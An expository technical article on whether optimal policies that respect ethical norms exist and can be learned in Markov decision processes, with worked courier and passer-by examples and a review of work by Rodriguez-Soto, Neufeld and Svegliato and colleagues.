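# Existence and learnability of ethically constrained optimal policies in Markov decision processes

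## Markov decision processes with a task and an ethical objective

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that chooses a sequence of actions whose results depend partly on chance. It is the standard setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The usual theory gives the agent a single reward and so a single goal, but an agent with both a task and ethical norms has at least two. This raises the questions of whether there is a way of acting that is best at the task among all those that respect the norms, and whether an ordinary learning algorithm, which receives one number per step, will learn it.

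### States, actions and values

A finite discounted MDP has a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, a reward $R(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ with $0\le\gamma<1$, and a distribution $\mu$ over starting states. By the Markov property, the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, distinguish planning from learning in practice by whether the agent knows $P$ and $R$. An agent that knows both can compute a good way of acting, while one that lacks either has to estimate it from experience, which is reinforcement learning.

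A bicycle courier has one parcel to deliver. From the depot she can take a shortcut through a pedestrian lane, which delivers the parcel in one step, or a long road, which takes two. Halfway along the long road a fallen branch lies on the cycle path, and she can ride past it or spend an extra step clearing it. Delivery earns a reward of 10, after which nothing more happens and every reward is zero. The discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. A norm forbids riding through the lane while people are walking in it, which they are half the time. For now, only the delivery reward counts.

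A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the most general sense, as Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, define it, a policy maps the whole history so far to probabilities of actions. A stationary policy looks only at the current state, and a deterministic stationary policy names one action per state and never randomises. The value of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

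$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\pi\Big].$$

From the depot, the shortcut is worth 10, the long road is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the long road with a stop for the branch is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ from then on. Write $V^*(s)$ and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the highest values that any policy can reach. They satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

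$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a'),\qquad V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

We can solve the courier's problem backwards, starting at the branch. Riding past it is worth 10 and clearing it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so $V^*$ there is 10. At the depot, the long road is then worth 9 and the shortcut 10, so she takes the shortcut.

Much of what follows leans on a classical theorem, for which Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, point to Howard's work of 1960: every finite discounted MDP has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every state at once, even against rivals that randomise and remember. Agarwal and colleagues start their proof with such a rival. After its first step, from $s$ to $s'$, its later behaviour is also the behaviour of some policy that starts afresh at $s'$, so by the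 Markov property memory cannot lift its future value above $V^*(s')$. It follows that $V^*(s)$ is at most the largest value, over actions, of $R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V^*(s')$. Now let a deterministic policy pick a maximising action in each state. Unroll the inequality for $n$ steps and the shortfall of this policy against $V^*$ is at most $\gamma^n$ times a fixed bound, which goes to zero. (Agarwal and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1. Nothing hangs on that: rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, or adding one constant to all of them, leaves the ranking of policies alone.)

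### Three rewards instead of one

The theorem requires a single reward that adds up over time. Designers often get one by combining several concerns beforehand. Nashed and colleagues, for example, model a power plant with one reward that covers service interruptions, overpriced power and the cost of storing the excess. A multi-objective MDP keeps the concerns separate by making both the reward and the value of a policy vectors. Two policies may then no longer be comparable, since each can have the higher value on a different component.

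In this literature, the reward vector for ethical problems has three parts. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) uses $(R_0,R_N,R_E)$, where $R_0$ is the task reward, $R_N \le 0$ is a penalty for violating norms, and $R_E \ge 0$ is a reward for praiseworthy acts. It keeps $R_N$ and $R_E$ separate so that an agent cannot accumulate praiseworthy acts while disregarding its norms. $V_0$, $V_N$ and $V_E$ denote the corresponding values, and $G=V_N+V_E$ denotes the total ethical value.

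Suppose riding through the lane among pedestrians costs 4. It happens half the time, so the expected penalty of the shortcut is 2. Suppose also that clearing the branch earns an ethical reward of 1, one step after the start and hence discounted to 0.9. From the depot:

| Courier's policy | $V_0$ | $V_N$ | $V_E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| Long road, ride past the branch | 9 | 0 | 0 |
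| Long road, clear the branch | 8.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Which of the three is best depends on how one ranks the columns. Linear scalarisation does it with a weighted sum. With weight 1 on the task and an ethical weight $w>0$ on both ethical parts, the score of a policy is $V_0+wG$. Because a weighted sum passes through sums and expectations, as Roijers and colleagues show for weights in general,

$$V_0^\pi+w\,(V_N^\pi+V_E^\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(R_0+w(R_N+R_E)\big)(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;\pi\Big].$$

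The right-hand side is the value of $\pi$ in an MDP with the same states, actions and transitions and the single reward $R_0+w(R_N+R_E)$. The weighted problem is therefore an ordinary MDP, so it has a deterministic optimal policy, the Bellman equation holds, and any standard algorithm applies. For the courier, the shortcut scores $10-2w$, riding past the branch scores $9$, and clearing it scores $8.1+0.9w$. The shortcut is best for $w$ below 0.5, riding past the branch for $w$ between 0.5 and 1, and clearing it for $w$ above 1.

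That step depends on linearity. Roijers and colleagues give a counterexample with the Tchebycheff function, which scores a value vector mainly by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With an ideal point of (3, 3), equal weights and no discounting, two successive rewards of (0, 3) and (3, 0) add up to the ideal point, which scores 0, but scoring each reward separately and adding the scores gives −3.03. An algorithm that sums scored rewards would therefore optimise a different objective from the score of the total.

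Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) raise two objections to weighted sums in *Scalar reward is not enough*. The first is that no linear weighting favours trade-offs in the concave parts of the Pareto front, the set of achievable value vectors that cannot be improved in one objective without getting worse in another. The second is that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order, a strict ranking in which a lower objective only breaks ties. The first objection has most force when policies must be deterministic, because allowing randomised policies makes the set of achievable values convex, for reasons given in the next few paragraphs. The second bears directly on ethics, where one wants norms to come first and the task second. It does not rule out weighted sums in every case, because an order with no scalar representation over all conceivable vectors can still have one over the values that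 a particular finite MDP allows. The weight theorem depends on this possibility.

### Occupancy measures

Policies are awkward to do algebra with, because the value of a half-and-half blend of two policies, state by state, is not in general the average of their values. A change of variables cures this. The occupancy measure of $\pi$ is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

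$$x^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\mu,\pi).$$

For any reward $R$, the value of a policy $\pi$ is then a weighted sum, $V^\pi=\sum_{s,a}x^\pi(s,a)R(s,a)$, where $V^\pi$ without a state is the average over starting states. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, prove this by swapping the sums over time and state-action pairs. They multiply the measure by $1-\gamma$ to make it a probability distribution; without that factor, its entries add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

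Not every non-negative vector is an occupancy measure. What flows into a state has to equal what flows out:

$$\sum_a x(s,a)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

These equations are linear, and together with $x\ge0$ they define a convex polytope, a bounded region with flat sides and finitely many corners. Conversely, each point $x$ of the polytope comes from a policy. Writing $x(s)$ for the sum of $x(s,a)$ over actions, this policy chooses $a$ in $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/x(s)$ wherever $x(s)>0$, and chooses arbitrarily elsewhere. Because $\gamma<1$, the flow equations have exactly one solution once the policy is fixed, so $x$ must be that policy's occupancy measure. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the occupancy measure, rather than the policy, as the primary solution of an MDP. *Constrained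 discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) restates the known result that for any policy, even one that depends on the past, some stationary randomised policy has the same occupancy measure and therefore the same value for every reward.

The corners of the polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. Later proofs use this fact repeatedly, so we prove both directions below.

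*A deterministic policy gives a corner.* Suppose its measure $x$ were a proper mixture of two points $y$ and $z$ of the polytope. Wherever $x(s,a)=0$, both $y(s,a)$ and $z(s,a)$ are zero, because neither can be negative. So $y$ and $z$ are positive only on actions the deterministic policy picks, and both equal $x$ by the uniqueness just noted.

*A corner comes from a deterministic policy.* Suppose a policy $\pi$ visits a state $s_0$ and picks an action $a$ there with probability $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. Let $\pi_1$ always pick $a$ in $s_0$, let $\pi_2$ never pick it and keep the other actions in their old proportions, and let both agree with $\pi$ in all other states. Both still reach $s_0$, since the choice of action there does not affect the path to a first visit. In some mixture of their occupancy measures, $a$ accounts for a share $\lambda$ of the frequency of $s_0$. The rule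 for recovering a policy from this mixture gives $\pi$, so the mixture is the measure of $\pi$. That measure lies strictly between two different points, so it is not a corner. In states with zero frequency, the choice of action does not affect the measure and can be made deterministic.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) splits a randomised policy in the same way for long-run average costs. The split then also requires every policy to have a single recurrent class of states, an assumption that is unnecessary with discounting.

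The courier's polytope is a triangle, with one corner for each row of the table. She has four deterministic policies, but two of them, "shortcut, and clear the branch" and "shortcut, and ride past it", produce the same behaviour because a courier who takes the shortcut never meets the branch. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) studies such coincidences in the finite-horizon case, where they complicate counting the corners. If every state has positive starting probability, each deterministic policy has its own corner.

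A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and its full set of maximisers consists of all mixtures of the best corners. Checking what *every* optimal policy does, including randomised ones, therefore only requires comparing finitely many deterministic policies, at most $|A|^{|S|}$ of them. The value vectors $(V_0,V_N,V_E)$ are a linear image of the polytope, so they also form a convex polytope, as *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) notes for any number of objectives. Its boundary therefore has no dents when randomised policies are included. However, a point on the edge between two corners can only tie for best under a weighted sum, so maximising that sum does not favour it over the corners.

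A constrained MDP expresses the second concern as limits and leaves the objective unchanged. The problem is to maximise $V_0^\pi$ over policies subject to $C_i^\pi\le d_i$ for $i=1,\dots,k$, where $C_i^\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of a cost $c_i(s,a)$ and $d_i$ is the amount allowed. The objective and the limits are both linear in the occupancy measure, so this is a linear programme that standard solvers can handle. However, the limits cut through the polytope and can create corners that don't correspond to any deterministic policy. If the courier may incur an expected penalty of at most 1, her best policy is to choose between the shortcut and riding past the branch with equal probability, which gives a task value of 9.5. The best deterministic policy within the limit gives 9. The best policy can also change with the starting distribution, so there may be no single policy that is optimal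 from every state.

### Writing the norms, then weighing them

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues divide the design of an ethical agent into two steps. *Reward specification* turns ethical knowledge into the functions $R_N$ and $R_E$. In their test case, the Public Civility Game, an agent finds garbage in its way. It receives a penalty of 10 for throwing the garbage at another agent and a reward of 10 for pushing it into a bin. *Ethical embedding* then combines these functions with the task reward into the single number the agent learns from. Either step can fail even if the other is done well. The penalties may misdescribe the norm, which no weight can correct, or the weight on an accurate penalty may be too small to keep the courier out of the pedestrian lane.

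The embedding problem, in their formulation, is to find positive weights such that *all* optimal policies of the weighted MDP are ethical-optimal, that is, best at the task among the policies whose ethical values are as high as possible. The condition has to cover all of them because the agent could follow any policy that ties for optimal. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) has a grid world in which a designer places a reward to steer an agent that has two equally good paths. The designer gets a payoff of 1 if the agent takes one path and 0 if it takes the other. The courier at $w=0.5$ is likewise indifferent between the shortcut and riding past the branch.

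The idea of giving an agent a second, ethical reward dates from the 2010s. Machine ethics, the study of how machines might behave ethically, had been growing since a workshop in 2006, and researchers began applying reinforcement learning to it around 2016. Riedl and Harrison proposed using stories to teach agents human values, and Abel, MacGlashan and Littman proposed reinforcement learning as a framework for ethical decisions. In 2017, Wu and Lin introduced a method that added a weighted ethical reward to the task reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed the papers published up to the start of 2024. The most common approach was changing the reward function, with 22 papers in the review's table, and 13 papers used multi-objective reinforcement learning. Only six papers contained a mathematical proof.

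Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no work with a linear weighting that guaranteed ethical behaviour. They also repeated a 2018 warning that, under such a weighting, the scale of the task reward heavily influences what the agent learns. In the courier example, she clears the branch at $w=1.2$. If the reward for a delivery triples and nothing else changes, the three scores become 27.6, 27 and about 25.4, and she returns to the pedestrian lane.

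## What an ethical policy is and when one exists

The required size of the ethical weight depends on which sense of "respecting the norms" the designer wants, and the phrase has at least four in this literature.

The strictest notion is a *violation-free* policy, which with probability 1 never breaks a norm from the given start. A *least-violating* policy maximizes $V_N$, so it may still break norms when violations are unavoidable. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define an *ethical* policy as one that maximizes each of $V_N$ and $V_E$ (Definition 3), and an *ethical-optimal* policy as one with the highest task value among the ethical policies (Definition 4). Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, use the most general notion, a *moral principle*, which is any function that labels each policy moral or immoral.

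These meanings have different existence conditions. An agent can have an ethical policy without having a violation-free one, and the reverse.

### Never breaking a norm

Suppose that $R_N(s,a)<0$ exactly when action $a$ in state $s$ has some chance of breaking a norm, and call the other actions harmless. A harmless action now can still lead to a place where every action breaks a norm, so the test has to look ahead. Start with all states, $S_0=S$, and repeatedly discard those that have no safe way on:

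$$S_{k+1}=\Big\{s\in S_k:\ \text{some action } a \text{ has } R_N(s,a)=0 \text{ and } \sum_{s'\in S_k}P(s'\mid s,a)=1\Big\}.$$

Each round either removes a state or changes nothing, so the sets stop shrinking after at most $|S|$ rounds. A violation-free policy exists from $s$ exactly when $s$ is in the final set, $S_\infty$.

One direction is immediate because every state of $S_\infty$ has a harmless action that surely leads back into $S_\infty$, and an agent that always takes such an action never breaks a norm.

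For the other direction, let $U$ be the set of all states from which some violation-free policy exists. Take a state in $U$ and such a policy. Any action the policy might take first is harmless, and any state that might come next is also in $U$, because the rest of the policy is violation-free from there. So each state in $U$ has a harmless action that always leads to a state in $U$. The set $U$ is contained in $S_0$, and if it is contained in $S_k$, then all its states pass the next round, so it is also contained in $S_{k+1}$. By induction, $U$ is contained in $S_\infty$.

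Suppose the courier's map also includes a walled yard and a steep alley. In the yard, every action breaks a norm, because the only way out is through a crowd and stopping blocks a fire exit. The alley leads to the customer, but on one ride in a hundred the courier's brakes fail and she rolls into the yard. The first round removes the yard. The second removes the alley because it can lead to the yard, even though riding down the alley breaks no norm. The depot remains because the courier can still take the long road.

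The test depends only on which transitions are possible, so a 1% chance removes the alley just as a 99% chance would. In a model where every action carries even a tiny risk of a violation, $S_\infty$ is empty and the test does not distinguish careful agents from reckless ones. In other models the test is too easy to pass, because an agent that stands still forever often breaks no norm.

The answer also depends on which variables the state includes. Nashed and colleagues point out that ethical behaviour may require state variables that the task does not need. If the courier can see from the depot whether the lane is empty, the depot becomes two states, and the shortcut is harmless in the one where the lane is empty. She can then take the lane half the time, which raises her best violation-free task value from 9 to 9.5.

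### Breaking norms as little as possible

Least-violating policies always exist. Maximising $V_N$ means solving an ordinary MDP whose only reward is $R_N$, so by the classical theorem a single deterministic policy is optimal from every state. The same holds for any single ethical reward, including the sum $R_N+R_E$.

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses one such reward, a fixed penalty for each action that the norms forbid, and calls a policy ethical if it maximises the value of that reward from every state. Two of the paper's propositions then begin with the condition that an ethical policy exists. With discounting, this condition is empty, because the Bellman equation always supplies one. (Neufeld also allows a discount factor of 1. Endless violations then add up to minus infinity, and if no policy can escape that total, every policy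 ties for best and counts as ethical.)

The maximum of $V_N$ is 0 exactly when a violation-free policy exists, provided $\gamma>0$, because a sum of terms that are never positive is zero only if every term is zero. When the maximum is below 0, the agent minimises the total discounted penalty, which may not minimise the number of violations, because discounting gives later violations less weight. With a penalty of 4 per violation and $\gamma=0.9$, one violation now lowers $V_N$ by 4, while two violations ten steps from now lower it by 8 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 2.8. Given that choice, a policy that maximises $V_N$ would commit the two later violations.

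Training may not find a least-violating policy even when one exists. Neufeld trained agents on a small version of Pac-Man, with a 5-by-3 grid and one ghost, under norms that forbid eating the ghost. An ordinary learner, rewarded only for the score, ate 0.851 ghosts per game. Agents that also learned from a penalty for violating the norms still ate 0.142. When a separate module blocked forbidden actions during play, these agents ate only 0.001. So a policy with almost no violations existed in this game, but 9,000 training games had not produced it.

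### Both ethical values at their maximum

With two ethical rewards, existence becomes a real question. The answer follows from an identity that measures how much a policy loses by each action it takes. For any reward, any policy $\pi$ and any starting state $s$,

$$V^*(s)-V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\pi\Big].$$

This follows from writing $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ as the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of $V^*(s_{t+1})$. The terms in $V^*$ then cancel in pairs. After $n$ steps, this leaves $V^*(s)$ minus the expected discounted rewards so far, minus $\gamma^n\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s_n)]$. The last term goes to zero because $V^*$ is bounded and $\gamma<1$.

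An action is greedy for a reward if $Q^*(s,a)=V^*(s)$ for that reward, so taking it does not reduce the best achievable return. No term in the sum is negative, so for $\gamma>0$ a policy reaches the maximum from $s$ exactly when, with probability 1, every action it takes is greedy.

Now apply this to $R_N$ and $R_E$ together, and let $D(s)$ be the set of actions in $s$ that are greedy for both.

*An ethical policy exists from every state if and only if no $D(s)$ is empty.* If some policy maximises both values from every state, then any action it takes first in $s$ is greedy for both $R_N$ and $R_E$, so $D(s)$ contains that action. Conversely, if no $D(s)$ is empty, a policy that picks an action from $D(s)$ in each state is greedy for both rewards and so maximises both values.

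The condition is weaker if only one starting state matters. We can check it with the iteration for violation-free policies, replacing "harmless" with "in $D(s)$". The agent needs a doubly greedy action that is certain to lead to states where it again has such an action. For example, a conflict in a part of the map that the courier can never reach from the depot rules out a policy that is ethical from every state, but not one that is ethical from the depot.

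There is also a test that needs no sets of actions. Solve three ordinary MDPs, with rewards $R_N$, $R_E$ and $R_N+R_E$. No policy can have $V_N+V_E$ above $\max V_N+\max V_E$, and a policy reaches that bound only by maximising both. So an ethical policy exists from the given start exactly when

$$\max_\pi\,(V_N^\pi+V_E^\pi)=\max_\pi V_N^\pi+\max_\pi V_E^\pi.$$

The courier passes. Her highest $V_N$ is 0, her highest $V_E$ is 0.9, and clearing the branch gives her both.

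An ethical policy may not exist, as when a passer-by hears a cry for help behind a locked gate. Trespassing to help scores $(R_N,R_E)=(-5,10)$, staying away scores $(0,0)$, and the episode then ends. The highest $V_N$ is 0, which requires staying away, and the highest $V_E$ is 10, which requires trespassing. Trespassing with probability $p$ yields $(-5p,10p)$, which misses at least one maximum for every $p$, so randomising does not help. The three-way test fails, with 5 on the left and 10 on the right, so there is no ethical policy and therefore no ethical-optimal one.

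The conflict may not appear in the immediate rewards. Suppose the passer-by must first choose between two streets, neither of which carries a reward. One leads to the gate, where trespassing is her only available action, and the other leads home. The greedy actions already differ at the corner because $Q^*$ includes later rewards.

### What "ought implies can" assumes

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming, in their Condition 1, that at least one ethical policy exists. They cite the maxim "ought implies can" and explain that if we want an agent to behave ethically, it must be able to do so. They use this condition to prove that a large enough ethical weight makes every optimal policy ethical-optimal.

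For norms, Definition 3 requires only that $V_N$ be as high as possible, so an ethical policy can still violate them. The paper's prose describes an ethical policy more strictly, as one that abides by all the norms while being as praiseworthy as possible, and the gloss also suggests that the condition guarantees an agent able to keep its norms. Suppose the pedestrian lane were the courier's only road and she could not wait. Her single policy would have $V_N=-2$ and $V_E=0$. Both are maximal, so the policy is ethical by definition and Condition 1 holds, even though she rides among pedestrians half the time.

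The passer-by is the reverse case. She can keep every norm by staying away, and Condition 1 fails.

So the condition neither implies nor follows from the existence of a violation-free policy. $V_N$ and $V_E$ each always have a maximum. Condition 1 adds only that a single policy reaches both, which assumes that duty and praise agree. A designer who wants the guarantee that the gloss suggests has to check separately that the start state lies in $S_\infty$.

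Definition 3 also makes praiseworthy acts compulsory wherever they are available, although ordinary morality usually treats them as optional. In the Public Civility Game, the agent can get past the garbage without throwing it at anyone or taking it to the bin. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call this policy "Regimented". It breaks no norm, but it is unethical under Definition 3 because $V_E$ could be higher.

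One way to resolve the conflict is to rank the concerns and maximise praise only among the least-violating policies. Under this ranking, the passer-by should stay away. When there are several moral values, ranking them is itself a moral choice. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on safety, comfort and achievement, with achievement being the agent's own task, and found that the ethical behaviour changed with the order of the values.

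### From an ethical policy to the best one at the task

Whenever an ethical policy exists, so does an ethical-optimal one. We first consider the case where an ethical policy exists from every state. We delete every action outside $D(s)$ from each state $s$. Each state keeps at least one action, so the result is still a finite discounted MDP. By the loss identity, every policy of this smaller MDP is ethical, and an ethical policy never takes a deleted action. By the classical theorem, the smaller MDP with the task reward $R_0$ has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state. This policy therefore has the highest task value among the ethical policies.

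If an ethical policy exists only from a given start state, the same argument works on the states that remain after the iteration, using only the doubly greedy actions that are certain to keep the process in those states. With a single ethical reward, $D(s)$ is the set of greedy actions. For violation-free policies, the argument uses the harmless actions that are certain to keep the process in $S_\infty$.

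This requirement never forces the agent to randomise, whereas a limit on the expected penalty can. Requiring a value to be at its maximum selects a flat side, edge or corner of the occupancy polytope. Any corner of that part is also a corner of the whole polytope, and so corresponds to a deterministic policy.

The agent must delete actions in all states before it computes the task values. Suppose the courier can take a south road that delivers the parcel in four steps, which is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, or a north road that reaches a junction in one step. From the junction, a crowded lane delivers the parcel in one more step and a permitted detour in six. The north road is worth 9 if the lane is counted. Both roads are ethically greedy at the depot, since she can still take the detour later. The ethical-optimal choice is the south road, but if she compares the roads by their unrestricted task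 values, she goes north, cannot use the lane and ends with 5.31.

In Neufeld's second proposition, the agent first keeps the actions with the highest ethical value in each state, then takes one of them with the highest task value. The proposition holds if "task value" means the best value that the remaining actions allow, but fails if it means the best value in the original problem, as the two-roads example shows.

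Neufeld describes the same problem with a vehicle that finds out it may not cross private land only when it reaches the boundary, and then has to turn back. The Pac-Man results show how much this can reduce performance. The ordinary learner won 68.5 per cent of its games. When forbidden actions were blocked during play, it won 46.6 per cent, and its average score fell from about 442 to 25. Agents that had learned with the penalty won 86.3 per cent under the same blocking and averaged 448.

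### Why the argument needs discounting

The proof used $\gamma<1$ to make the leftover term vanish. Suppose instead that the ethical reward is undiscounted, and that the courier has found a wallet. At each step she can hand it in, for an ethical reward of 1 and a task reward of $-1$, or keep carrying it, for a reward of 0 on both. The ethical value is then the probability that she ever hands the wallet in, and the highest possible value is 1.

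Handing the wallet in now has an ethical action-value of 1, and so does carrying on, because the courier can still hand it in at the next step. Both actions are therefore greedy, and the procedure deletes neither. Carrying on is better for the task at every step, so the procedure returns a policy under which she keeps the wallet forever, with an ethical value of 0. None of her actions forfeits any ethical value, so the whole loss comes from the leftover term, which stays at 1.

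A better procedure would not make the result hold, because this example has many ethical policies but no ethical-optimal one. With the task's discount kept at 0.9, if she hands the wallet in after $n$ steps, her task value is $-0.9^n$, which gets closer to 0 the longer she waits. Every policy that is certain to hand it in has a task value below 0, and another such policy always does better by waiting longer.

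If the ethical reward is also discounted by a factor of 0.9, carrying on is worth 0.9, so handing the wallet in is the only greedy action. An ethical-optimal policy then exists, but the duty is now to return the wallet at once rather than at some point.

This difficulty comes from duties to bring something about, which an agent can postpone without ever breaking them. Penalties alone do not create it. As long as the highest undiscounted $V_N$ is finite, the leftover term is never positive, so an agent that takes only greedy actions loses nothing. The iteration for violation-free policies does not involve $\gamma$.

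### A yes-or-no principle on policies

Svegliato and colleagues keep ethics out of the reward altogether. Their *ethically compliant autonomous system* has three parts: a decision-making model for the task, such as an MDP; an ethical context, which holds the morally relevant information; and a moral principle $\rho$, which assigns "moral" or "immoral" to each policy. The system looks for an *optimal moral policy*,

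$$\max_\pi V^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad\rho(\pi),$$

and is *realisable* if at least one policy satisfies $\rho$. The *price of morality* is the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best policy without the principle and the value of the optimal moral policy. Being ethical in the sense of Definition 3 is one possible choice of $\rho$, and then the optimal moral policies are the ethical-optimal ones.

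Because $\rho$ can be any function, there is no single existence test, and a realisable system need not have an optimal moral policy. Suppose the courier must use the shortcut with a probability $p$ strictly below one half. If she otherwise rides past the branch, her task value is $9+p$, which can get arbitrarily close to 9.5 but never reach it. This problem cannot arise if policies must be deterministic, since there are finitely many of them, or if $\rho$ amounts to linear equations and non-strict linear inequalities in the occupancy measure. In the second case, a linear programme either finds an optimal moral policy or shows that no moral policy exists.

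All three of the paper's worked examples are meant to be of this linear kind. Each is a simplified version of an ethical theory:

- Divine command theory, on which acts are right or wrong because a deity commands or forbids them, becomes a list of forbidden states that the agent must have no chance of entering.
- Prima facie duties, which can conflict and outweigh one another, become penalties for neglected duties, with a tolerance for their expected total. Such a system is realisable when the smallest achievable total is within the tolerance.
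- Virtue ethics becomes the requirement that each action match what a moral exemplar did in the same state in some recorded trajectory.

The definitions and the linear programmes differ slightly. By definition, the principle for forbidden states applies in every state, so a single state with no safe action makes the system unrealisable, even if the agent never goes there. The programme's constraint multiplies the chance of entering a forbidden state by the occupancy measure, so it applies only in states that the agent visits. Checking whether any policy satisfies this constraint is the same as applying the $S_\infty$ test, with entry into a forbidden state as the violation. The difference arises because Svegliato and colleagues translate principles into constraints by recovering the policy from its occupancy measure, which means dividing zero by zero in unvisited states.

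The constraint for virtue ethics has a different flaw. It limits the occupancy of each approved state-action pair to 1, but occupancy is a discounted frequency and can exceed 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, for example, a car that arrives after three steps and then stays put has an occupancy of about 7.3 for staying. As written, the programme could therefore exclude a policy that copies the exemplar perfectly. Raising the limit to $1/(1-\gamma)$ would fix this.

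Realisability is also a poor test of whether an agent can do its task ethically. Svegliato and colleagues introduce it for cases in which ethics and the task are incompatible, but a car that never leaves its parking space enters no forbidden road state, so the system is realisable. The car's failure to go anywhere shows up only in the price of morality.

They measured the value lost to ethical constraints in a simulated city. A car drives between two places, choosing its roads and whether to drive 10 miles per hour below the speed limit, at the limit or 10 above it. Pedestrian traffic is heavy with probability 0.2. The table gives the loss on three trips, as a percentage of the value of the best policy without ethical constraints.

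| Framework | Setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | No high speed | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden states | Also no normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Exemplar | Cautious driving | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
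| Exemplar | Also avoids highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

Two rows are identical, although they come from different ethical theories, because the car drives the same way under both. The fastest driving either setting permits is normal speed in light traffic and low speed in heavy traffic. The largest prices come from the exemplar who avoids highways and the areas around the school and the college, which forces the car onto another route.

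Svegliato and colleagues also ran a user study with seven planning and robotics experts, who knew MDPs but had no background in ethics. Each expert implemented the same requirements twice, once by editing the reward function and once by filling in the framework of duties. The requirements were that the car never drive at high speed in heavy pedestrian traffic and that lesser offences happen at most once in expectation. With the framework, every resulting policy met the requirements and was optimal for the task. With edited rewards, most policies either broke the limit or were slower than necessary. Mean development time was 24 minutes with the framework and 45 with edited rewards.

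Seven people is a small sample, and the choice of norm probably favoured the framework. The norm allowed at most one offence in expectation, and the framework of duties takes such a tolerance as a direct input. Meeting this kind of limit often requires a randomised policy, which an edited reward cannot single out. A flat prohibition would have been a fairer test of whether experts can express norms through rewards.

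## Which norms can be written as penalties

The existence results above take the ethical reward as given. To construct it, a designer must translate norms into the penalties $R_N$, which assumes three things about the norms. First, the current state and action determine whether the agent is violating a norm, or at least how likely that is. Second, separate violations add up, with later ones discounted. Third, two policies with the same expected total penalty are equally acceptable, whatever happens in individual runs.

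Ordinary norms can break any of these assumptions. Suppose the courier must hand in any cash before her shift ends. Ending the shift is a violation only if she still owes cash, which her position doesn't show. If a first offence brings only a warning, two violations are far more than twice as bad as one. And a courier who commits one violation on every ride has the same expected total as one who commits a hundred on one ride in a hundred and none on the rest, though most employers would treat them differently. Adding the cash owed and the number of past violations to the state fixes the first two problems, but the third needs limits that apply to each episode separately.

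### From a rulebook to a penalty

Neufeld's 2022 method automatically checks whether an action in a given state complies with a normative system. The system consists of regulative norms, which state what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted; constitutive norms, which state that one thing counts as another; and a priority order for resolving conflicts. In the Pac-Man experiments, the only duty was to be benevolent. Two constitutive norms stated that eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person, and that eating a person counted as not being benevolent. No rule explicitly forbade eating blue ghosts, but the prohibition followed from the duty and the two constitutive norms.

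Neufeld derives such conclusions using defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligation whose rules can have exceptions. Strict rules always hold, and defeasible rules hold unless a contrary rule defeats them. A third kind, the defeater, only blocks other conclusions, so it suits permissions. For example, a traffic code might forbid proceeding at a red light but permit turning right if it is safe, where turning right counts as proceeding under a constitutive norm.

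At each training step, a labelling function lists the facts that hold in the current state, and a theorem prover works out what follows from them and the rules. If the prover can show that the norms forbid action $a$ in state $s$, then $R_{N,p}(s,a)=p$ for a fixed penalty $p<0$, and otherwise $R_{N,p}(s,a)=0$. Neufeld calls the original MDP with this second reward a *compliance MDP*. Computing the penalty requires the labelling function but not the transition probabilities.

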